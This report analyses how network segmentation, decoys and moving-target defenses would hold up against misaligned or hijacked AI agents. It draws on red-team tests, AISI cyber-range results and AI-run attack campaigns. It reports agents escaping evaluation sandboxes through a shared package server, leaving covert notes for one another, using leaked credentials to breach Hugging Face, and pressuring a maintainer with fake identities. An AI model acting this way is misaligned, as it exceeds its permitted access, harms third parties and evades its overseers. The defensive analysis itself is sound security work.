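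Under the strictest segmentation policy, the testers still found all 99 machines, but only 130 open services, compared with 293 on the flat network. They could reach the data under every policy because administrators always had a way in. When production and development were separate, the testers went from the first jump host to an application's own jump host and from there to the database. Under the strictest policy, they also had to find one more machine with access to a new set of servers.

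The same keys worked everywhere, so the testers only had to find a permitted route. If each machine had required separate credentials, they would also have had to steal or guess some of those. The test therefore isolates the effect of segmentation fairly well, but it probably understates what segmentation could achieve together with zero trust's identity checks.

### The claim of a 22-fold delay

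Illumio (2020) announced that microsegmentation slows attackers by a factor of up to 22. This figure compares the 11 hours attackers took on a segmented network of 1,000 machines with the 30 minutes they took on a flat network of 100. The larger network alone would have added time, and nobody ran the test on a flat network of 1,000 machines.

The 11 hours is also a calculated figure, which Bishop Fox got by adding up the scans as if they had run one after another, to make the result comparable with earlier runs. The testers actually ran their scans of the large network in parallel and got the data in 1 hour 51 minutes. That was only 3.7 times the flat baseline, and shorter than the run with the same policy on 100 machines. An AI agent can easily run scans in parallel, so the actual time is a better guide to how much segmentation would delay one.

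Illumio's software enforced the policy through firewall rules on each machine. On the larger networks, the testers also read these rules to find out which machines they could contact next, so they no longer had to scan for them. Segmentation enforced this way gives an agent with administrator rights a partial map of the network.

In a separate account of the project, Bishop Fox describes the tests as in some ways a best case for attackers, with "no alarms to avoid setting off". On the flat network, the firewalls blocked nothing, so defenders would have had no blocked connections to notice. Under the strictest policy, 97% of the testers' connections failed, which a defender who was watching would almost certainly have noticed.

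### Red teams on working networks

Tests on real organisations' networks include working defenders, but have no flat (unsegmented) copy of the network for comparison. CISA (2024) describes a test of a US federal agency that lasted about eight months in 2023. The red team imitated a foreign state's hackers and started from outside the network without warning the defenders. It worked with the defenders for three of the eight months.

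The red team broke into an unpatched web server at the agency and took over the whole group of Solaris machines behind it. The team could not continue from there into the Windows network because it had no credentials for it. It got into that network separately through a phishing email, found a file of administrators' passwords and eventually controlled the whole Windows domain. The defenders noticed none of this during the first phase.

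Limits on outbound traffic only partly protected the agency. Some valuable Solaris servers had no internet access, so the team reached them by tunnelling through servers that did. The most sensitive servers in the Windows network had no noticeable extra access restrictions. The team also changed the firewall rules on a server it controlled, and the agency's monitoring did not detect the change.

CISA later tested two organisations at the same time with similar methods. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the red team took full control of both organisations' Windows domains and reached their cloud systems. One organisation, in the government services sector, never noticed the intrusion. The red team checked this by reading the emails of the organisation's security staff.

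The other, a water utility, isolated three phished computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The red team then had to continue as if an intruder were already inside. From there it found a service account's password in a plain text file and took over the domain. The utility's good defenses against phishing had not removed that password, which an agent inside the network might also have found.

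An egress limit did help the utility at one point. The red team logged in to a machine guarding the route to the water control network, but its malicious program could not run there because the machine had no outbound internet access. The defenders then quarantined the machine. An agent that didn't need an internet connection might have got further.

Neither organisation applied Microsoft's conditional access policies to workload identities, the accounts that programs use. CISA's red team has never seen, during its assessments, an organisation use this feature, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). These tests therefore provide no evidence about one of the controls most relevant to an AI agent with its own account.

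### Zero trust in the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department uses attackers to test whole zero trust systems, but it scores the systems against a checklist of 152 activities, 91 at the "target" level and 61 at the "advanced" level. In spring 2024, a team tested Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud version of Microsoft Office. According to NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre that took part, the other participants included the research organisation MITRE, Army threat specialists and Microsoft.

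After two months of preparation and a month of testing, Flank Speed achieved all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones, according to PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for digital services. DefenseScoop reported that Flank Speed and Thunderdome, a zero trust system from the Defense Information Systems Agency, each achieved all 152 activities.

Both results come from purple teams, in which attackers and defenders work together. In *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Assessment*, a leaflet from the US Air Force's 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron, planners identify critical assets and define scenarios based on known attackers' methods, and the attacking team then simulates an attack. These exercises are a good way to find missing controls and teach defenders to use the ones they have. They don't measure how far an attacker would get with a free choice of methods, or how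 long a misaligned agent could work within its permissions before anyone objected.

A fairer comparison would test a new system and the one it replaces against the same attackers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that earlier tests had shown that the department's previous security system, the Joint Regional Security Stack, could not help defenders withstand realistic attacks. The department began replacing it with zero trust in fiscal year 2021. DOT&E judged from its assessments that even partial zero trust could help if experienced defenders supported it. But it warned that staff shortages limited how well its red teams could imitate foreign states, so a good result against these teams might not hold against a stronger attacker.

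### Breach statistics

Records of real breaches would avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they are hard to interpret. In a survey by Cisco, which sells segmentation products, organisations that had fully segmented their networks took an average of 20 days to contain and recover from a breach, compared with 29 days for the others. If segmentation caused the whole difference, it would cut that time by 31%.

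That is unlikely. An organisation that can segment its network completely must know which machines it has and what they communicate with, and this knowledge speeds up recovery even without segmentation. It probably also has more security staff and better backups. Such organisations may also be rare. Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025), another vendor's survey, found that more than 90% of organisations use some segmentation but only about 35% use microsegmentation.

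Better detection can distort the average as well. Suppose one company has a single breach that takes 29 days to fix. A second company has an identical breach and also detects a minor one that takes 11 days. Its average is 20 days, although it fixed the serious breach no faster.

Insurers' claims data would have some of the same problems, because companies that buy one security control tend to buy others. An analyst could try to correct for this by comparing similar companies, or the same company before and after segmentation. Even then, the data would mostly describe outsiders who broke in. If an agent misused its own access, the company might not classify that as a breach, and so might never record it.

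### Red-team tests of changing addresses

The best-known early test of moving target defense came from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Kewley, Fink and colleagues tested a system called DYNAT in *Dynamic approaches to thwart adversary intelligence gathering* (2001). DYNAT kept changing the IP addresses and port numbers in packets. Software on each client calculated the current values from a secret key and the time, and a gateway in front of the servers translated them back to the real ones.

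Kewley and colleagues ran two tests on an experimental network. One showed that DYNAT could disrupt an attacker's efforts to learn about the network from its traffic, and the other that it could help intrusion detection tools notice the attacker. Even a red team that knew in detail how DYNAT worked could not identify a critical server. Encryption was essential, because an attacker who could read the packets could recognise a web server from its replies, whatever its address.

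The red team did not have the key. As with MT6D, an AI agent on a machine that had the key might not have noticed the changes.

*DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) describes a related experiment that tested automatic responses to attacks. Most attacks were run twice, first with only prevention and detection and then with automatic responses added. The responses improved security. DARPA usually modelled its red teams on well-resourced opponents such as foreign intelligence agencies. The paired design makes this useful evidence for acting quickly on alarms, but the experiment doesn't show that moving addresses on a schedule works.

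### Scripted attacks on moving networks

Human testers are expensive and change their methods as they learn, so later researchers often replaced them with scripts. Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias, in *Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*, used an attack that red teamers at Sandia National Laboratories had put together from methods seen in real intrusions. They ran it on an emulated company network with and without changing addresses. The attacker was mainly outside the network, and the measure was how many steps of the attack worked:

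| Step | Fixed addresses | Changing addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the network | Completed | Thwarted |
| Get a user to download malicious code | Completed | Partially completed |
| Run the code on the user's machine | Completed | Completed |
| Spread to other machines | Completed | Partially thwarted |
| Open a remote connection | Completed | Partially thwarted |
| Copy data out | Completed | Partially thwarted |

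"Partially thwarted" means the defense could stop the step if defenders supplied more information or acted on what the system had already recorded. The changes added about 30 milliseconds of network delay.

Much of the benefit probably came from access rules rather than movement. The controller created routes only between permitted pairs of machines, such as a workstation and a server, and refused connections between workstations. Scans failed because machines did not respond to unauthorized senders. A static network with the same rules might have stopped the same attack steps, but Van Leeuwen and colleagues did not test one. They caution that an attack from inside the network could produce markedly different results.

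In *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses* (2016), Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues also used an automated attack, which spread through the network and stole data. They measured how well two moving defenses protected the network and how much they disrupted legitimate work. Such tests are easy to repeat, but unlike a person or an AI agent, a script can't change approach when an address expires.

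Some designs have had even less testing. Green and colleagues reviewed four network designs in 2015 and found that, for three of them, at least one property essential to their effectiveness had not been specified or tested. Nobody had measured, for example, how MT6D's constant address changes affected nearby routers.

### Lincoln Laboratory's three conditions

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with funding from the US Defense Department, analysed why moving defenses fail. Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, set three conditions. They divide everything an attacker could target into a static part $S$ and a moving part $D$. The first condition, coverage, requires that

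$$I(D;S) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad S \text{ is not exploitable}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The static part must reveal nothing about the moving part and must not be enough on its own for an attack.

The second condition, unpredictability, requires a large entropy $H(D)$, so that the attacker has too many possibilities to guess from. The third is timeliness. If $D_t$ is the state of the moving part at time $t$, and an attacker with all the necessary information needs time $T$ to attack, then

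$$I(D_{t_0+T}; D_\tau) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \tau \le t_0$$

Nothing the attacker has observed up to time $t_0$ should help by the time the attack is complete.

Hobson and colleagues treat partial coverage as no coverage, because attackers can concentrate on the parts that don't move. Their main example is address space layout randomization. On the Linux systems they examined, it moved a program's libraries among $2^{28}$ positions but often left the main program at a fixed one, and that program alone contained enough code for an attack. The libraries also kept the same distances from one another, so an attacker who found one could work out where the others were.

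Address shuffling also fails the coverage condition if an agent can look up a host by name, because the name stays the same and always resolves to the current address. The three conditions come from an analysis of known weaknesses, not from tests with attackers.

### Controlled comparisons and insiders

The evidence is strongest for decoys, because the Tularosa study randomly assigned professional red teamers to networks with or without them. All of the red teamers started inside the network. The evidence for segmentation is Bishop Fox's comparison, which also started attackers inside but used only one team and had a sponsor that sold the product. The evidence for moving target defense consists of DYNAT's early tests and comparisons that used scripted attacks, supported by formulas and simulations. The contests that tested network hiding had no comparison, because nobody invited the same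 entrants to attack an ordinary server.

Both tests that started the attacker inside the network modelled an intruder trying to move beyond an initial foothold. Unlike an AI agent, the attacker had no legitimate job to do there, so the tests did not measure how well defenders can tell harmful actions from ordinary work.

### What delay is worth

Bishop Fox's results show that segmentation can delay an attacker, but the value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders respond. Suppose an attack takes time $T$ and the defenders need an average time $R$ to notice and stop it. If they are equally likely to stop it at any moment, the attacker succeeds with probability

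$$e^{-T/R}$$

The table applies this to three of Bishop Fox's times. The response times are illustrative.

| Average response time | No segmentation (30 minutes) | Separate applications (2 hours 15 minutes) | Separate tiers (4 hours 45 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 hours | 94% | 75% | 55% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The strictest segmentation almost eliminates the attacker's chance of success when the response time is an hour, but has little effect on it when the response time is 30 days.

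The table may understate the benefit of segmentation, because blocked connections also help defenders notice an attack sooner, provided someone recognises them. At the government services organisation in CISA's 2026 test, staff reviewed alerts from the red team's activity, could not work out who owned the system involved, and dismissed the alerts as a false positive.

Delays can also be much shorter than in Bishop Fox's tests. In *Keep telling yourself*, an undated news release from Sandia National Laboratories, a member of the laboratory's red team says fortified systems take longer to break into, but "on the order of minutes, not hours". A faster attacker would also shorten the delay. If an AI agent worked ten times as fast as Bishop Fox's testers, it would get through the strictest segmentation in less than 30 minutes. Defenders who took an hour to respond would face a 62% chance of losing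 the data, about the same as against the human testers on a flat network.

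## Tests against automated and AI attackers

In November 2026, an AI model broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, although no security team was responding. This result makes defenses that rely on wearing an intruder out look much weaker. Required logins and restrictive settings have worked better, and they stopped an AI agent in a real campaign in May. Changing network addresses remains almost untested against AI agents.

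### Human limits that software does not share

The professional red teamers in the Tularosa study worked for one day, and the decoys seem to have frustrated them. A program can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of seven models with different budgets of tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In these tests, performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and did not level off, so each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same gain.

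Software can also make several attempts in parallel. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, five independent runs give it an 83% chance of at least one success. On a live network the runs would not be fully independent, because defenders who notice one copy of the agent may close the route the others are using.

Restarting an attack costs an AI attacker little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that a 100-million-token attempt to attack one simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model finished the attack. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour.

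A company pays for its own agent's tokens and can cap them. If a coding agent usually fixes a bug with 2 million tokens and has now used 50 million, it is either stuck or doing something else, and both are reasons to stop it. A cap does less against an agent that writes an ordinary scanning program and leaves it running, since that program uses no tokens.

### A hardened network without defenders

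AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route planted for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one has stronger controls and no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

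AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

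Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This behavior weakens one argument for unusual defenses, that an automated attacker will only try methods already written down.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. The Zero Energy network had automated security controls, but nobody monitored it or responded. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

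The missing defenders could have made a large difference. By the formula used for Bishop Fox's red team, if defenders took eight hours on average to respond, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would succeed 15% of the time, and one lasting 5 hours 18 minutes would succeed 52% of the time. If they took one hour on average, even the shorter attack would succeed only about 0.5% of the time. These figures assume that the agent does something noticeable throughout the attack.

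A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. This makes the test less informative about outside attackers and more informative about an agent that already runs inside. The coding agent would start with even more access, because it has a working login and can read internal files. AISI plans to test starting from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

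AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse much hacking work. A hijacked agent would normally still have these safeguards, but a misaligned agent might not apply them to its own plans. AISI also told the models to attack, so the results measure what a model can do, not how often an agent would attack unprompted.

### What happened to the older scores

A week after the Zero Energy result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on three other new ranges with stronger security measures than the early ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards.

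AISI's best-known earlier range, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts on four subnets. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders or penalty for setting off alerts.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. A budget of 100 million tokens raised Opus 4.6's average to 16. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

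About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview broke that record by finishing 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder.

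GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on a weakly defended network but failed every attempt at a hardened one. More time or different instructions might have changed the result, but the comparison is fairly good evidence that ordinary hardening stops some capable models. The hardening did not work for long. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and two newer models had beaten the same network by mid-November.

AISI has trouble measuring the best models even on shorter tasks. It estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the collection, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to find the models' limits.

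Staying unnoticed has improved less. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an AI security company, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

If this pattern holds for newer models, detection is more worth improving than delay. Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The same model later solved Zero Energy, so either Irregular used a stricter standard for "fully hardened" or the foothold in AISI's test helped a lot.

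### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ARTEMIS, a system that coordinates several AI agents, with ten human professionals and six existing agents on a real university network of about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. ARTEMIS came second overall. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct.

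One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with the study's estimate of $60 an hour for a professional. The agents were better than people at working through a long list of hosts and at following several leads at once, but they raised more false alarms and struggled with programs that require a mouse and a screen.

The test ran on a working network with its normal monitoring, but the IT staff knew about it and manually approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The ranking therefore reflects how well participants found flaws, but it is weak evidence of how far they would have got if staff had blocked those actions. Participants had up to ten hours of active work, whereas a normal test lasts one or two weeks, and this limit probably hurt the people more than the software. There were too few participants to test whether the differences were statistically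 significant.

The models behind ARTEMIS are about a year old, so current agents can do at least as well as its results show. This applies even more to Incalmo, a 2025 project by some of the researchers behind the Perry decoy tests. They found that the language models of the time could not complete attacks across ten emulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts when they had to write every command themselves. Incalmo let a model choose a general action, such as scanning a network, which ordinary software then carried out. With this help, models succeeded on nine of the ten networks. Mythos Preview and the Astra models no longer need it.

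Companies can use the same ability defensively. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several models look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and its staff fixed several real problems the models found. A company could have an agent run a similar search from the coding agent's machine, which would test what that machine can actually reach as well as what the firewall rules imply it can reach.

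### Real campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign run mostly by AI. A group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each attack.

The model sometimes exaggerated its findings, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. Anthropic noticed the campaign through activity on its own service and banned the accounts. A developer would have no such activity to observe if an attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a security company, points out that the attack was visible only when its requests were viewed together. A policy engine that judges each request alone would miss such an attack.

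Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described the most informative failure, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker gave DeepSeek control of an attack system and sent it instructions through Telegram. In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent chose which software to target, found machines running it and tried to break in, with no sign of human help after the first instruction.

The agent first chose a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and one vulnerable target, but the attack needed a setting that the target's owner had not turned on. The agent then switched to a more widely used program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations listed in China, contacted roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. One had forms that the attack could have used, but they all required a login. The agent then scanned more than 50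 further targets and found no open forms.

A login requirement and a restrictive setting protected software that its owners had not updated. Unit 42 calls the margin narrow, because weaker default settings would have let the agent in. Network hiding would have kept the machines off the agent's list, since the agent found them through a search engine for internet-connected devices. None of this shows what the agent would have done with a valid account inside a network.

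The attacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Those attacks targeted different software, so the results are not a fair comparison between a person and an AI. The agent also exposed the operation by accidentally publishing the attacker's files on the internet, which is how Unit 42 was able to read the agent's logs.

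In another Unit 42 investigation, summarised by OODA Loop, an attacker with access to a company's internal systems used AI agents to map them, search the company's source code and take its most powerful credentials in less than ten hours. Investigators estimated that human red teams would have needed about two weeks. Part of the account comes from what the attacker told the investigators during negotiations, but the order of events matches the route open to the coding agent, from source code to credentials.

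### Attackers that learn how a target moves

Researchers have done much less testing of moving defenses against programs that adapt to them. In 2023, Vugrin and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories published a study of address randomization on a type of data network used in many military aircraft. They found that randomization could confuse an intruder, but that designers have to make the address sequence hard for a machine-learning program to predict.

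Such a network has only 31 addresses for devices, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. How much a predictor can add depends on how the defense chooses addresses. Suppose it uses all 31 in random order before repeating any, like a dealer going through a pack of cards. An attacker who remembers the earlier addresses has a 1 in 31 chance at the start of each cycle but knows the last address for certain. Averaged over the cycle, the chance of a correct guess is

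$$\frac{1}{31}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{31}\right) \approx 13\%$$

This is four times the rate for blind guessing, and achieving it requires no machine learning. A learning program could find subtler patterns, such as those produced by a weak random number generator. It should find nothing useful in addresses computed from a secret key with a sound hash function, as in random host mutation. For an agent inside the network, stealing the key or looking up the name is probably easier than predicting the sequence.

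In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2020), Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn rewards. The attacker tries to gain control of servers while a defender decides when to reset them. Each side trains against the other's earlier strategies until neither finds a much better response. This attacker is a tougher opponent than a fixed script, but the servers exist only as a few numbers in a simulation, and the attacker can use only the actions that the researchers included.

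In most work of this kind, the defender does the learning, as in Li's design. Farhad and colleagues review studies that use reinforcement learning to choose when and how to change a network. They note that these studies usually rely on simulations with inconsistent assumptions about the attacker.

No published study appears to have tested address shuffling against a language-model agent. The closest evidence comes from scripted attacks, but a language model, unlike a script, can read the error, guess that the address has changed and look up the name again. A useful experiment would give the same agent the same task on a network with fixed addresses and on one with shuffled addresses, with and without access to name lookups, and count failed connections as well as successes.

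Farhad and colleagues include an attacker with a stolen password, which is closer to an agent's position than their other scenarios. They calculate that this attacker has a 16% chance of success when routes change every 10 seconds, compared with 4% for one who has to exploit a flaw to get in. The stolen password also cuts the estimated time to finish the attack from 311 seconds to 160. They measured how long it took to copy the data out, and found that route changes raised it from about 2.5 seconds to 14.8. A login therefore removes much of the protection, although moving routes still interrupt a transfer.

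### Rotation periods for the measured times

The formula $S = 1 - T/P$ gives the chance that an attack of length $T$ finishes before the next scheduled change, when changes come every $P$. To keep that chance at or below $S$, a company has to choose

$$P \le \frac{T}{1-S}$$

The next table applies this to the Zero Energy times and to two scripted attacks from earlier studies.

| Attack | Time needed | Longest period for a 50% chance | Longest period for a 10% chance |
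|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 85 hours | 47 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 31 hours | 17 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 10.6 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Connell and colleagues' script | 28 seconds | 56 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Farhad and colleagues' script, one step | 8 seconds | 16 seconds | 9 seconds |

Changing addresses every five hours would apparently have defeated every Zero Energy run. Basing the period on the median run would be less safe, because the fastest run would still have a 69% chance of succeeding with a 17-hour period. Addresses would also have to change more often as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, and another gain of that size would cut the median time to about five and a half hours.

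But the first three rows are based on the assumption that an address change forces the agent to restart the whole attack. In reality, a change interrupts only the step in progress, and the agent would keep its tools, its notes, any passwords it had found and any hosts it already controlled.

Suppose the median run consisted of 32 equal steps, the number in The Last Ones. Each would take about 29 minutes. If addresses change every hour on the hour, and the agent can look up the new ones immediately, it completes two steps between changes and finishes in 16 hours instead of 15.4. Changes at random times cause more trouble, because the agent cannot plan around them. If they come every $P$ on average, and each one makes the agent restart its current step of length $T$, the expected time for a step is

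$$P\left(e^{T/P} - 1\right)$$

With random changes once an hour on average, the run takes about 20 hours. With changes every 10 minutes, it takes about 90 hours, and the cost rises from $168 to nearly $1,000 if it grows in proportion to time. That delay would be useful, especially if the company's defenders respond within a day.

However, an agent needs a valid address for only part of each step. It spends much of the time planning, reading and writing code, and an address change doesn't interrupt that work. If it needs the address for only one minute in each step, changes at random intervals averaging 10 minutes add less than two minutes to the entire run.

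Those changes would still cause three or four failed connections. If the company catches one failure in five and stops the agent at once, it has about a 49% chance of stopping the attack before it finishes. If it catches only one in a hundred, the chance is about 3%.

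## Paths through shared services and leaked credentials

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. Blocking both direct and indirect routes to the internet would probably have prevented most of the attacks. Hiding services or changing addresses would have made little difference.

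All the agents were working on hacking challenges with some of their normal safeguards switched off. The cases are therefore good evidence of what containment may have to withstand, but we can't infer much from them about how often an ordinary agent would misbehave.

### A package server with internet access

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server that downloaded packages from the internet. Many workloads logged in to this server with the same credential.

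The server gave the agents two routes that OpenAI had not intended, one to other agents and one to the internet. The shared credential let agents write files as well as read them, and from 12 May they left notes for one another on the server. OpenAI found that they could do this without exploiting any flaw. From 26 May, agents exploited flaws in the server to send requests through it to outside addresses. By Bhushan's distinction, the notes were an authority failure and the internet access was a containment failure.

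On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package server.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Separate sandboxes do little to isolate agents that can all write to the same server.

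Once online, the agents found credentials that other people had exposed. On 10 July, one of them found 14 logins for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and all 14 allowed changes to the site's content. Using these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, agents ran code on 41 production workers and copied four private code repositories. The agents had also taken a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network, which got them past the network-level protection around its code. They went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

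Narrow permissions stopped one agent from going further. It had obtained a temporary credential that covered a single machine, and Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

An internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant they were. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to the agents, and on-call staff allowed the evaluation to continue. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems 14 days later.

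The agents' heavy use of the package server made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had administrator access to it, took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the server. The rebuilt server went online early on 6 July. Within 47 hours, agents were using it to reach the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. They also resumed leaving notes, because the server accepted some changes without a login.

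Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its internal systems. It stopped the evaluations and later removed the package server from the test environment. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that Hugging Face closed the paths the agents had used, rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced credentials. Hugging Face also improved its detection and its admission controls, which check a workload before a cluster runs it.

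### Internet access that the testers allowed

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

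In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nothing limited which sites the agents could use or what they could do there. No isolation failed, and AISI saw no agent try to break out of its sandbox. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

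AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved within its rules.

### Test environments left open by mistake

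After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. The tests used environments from Irregular, an AI security company. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

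The models got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, all in environments from the same partner. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

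In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that the outside systems were part of a simulation. It revised this explanation after a later analysis found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. A working network block would have stopped the models whatever they believed, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

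Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, to keep the keys for using the model outside the sandbox, and to verify the isolation before each evaluation. Prompts should tell an agent not to use the internet instead of claiming that it can't. For its internal tests, Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

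### What each defense would have changed

None of the three organisations assessed its case against all four main defenses. The table's entries are judgements, based on the organisations' accounts, about what would probably have happened.

| Defense | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network hiding | Some delay | No effect | Could have protected some targets |
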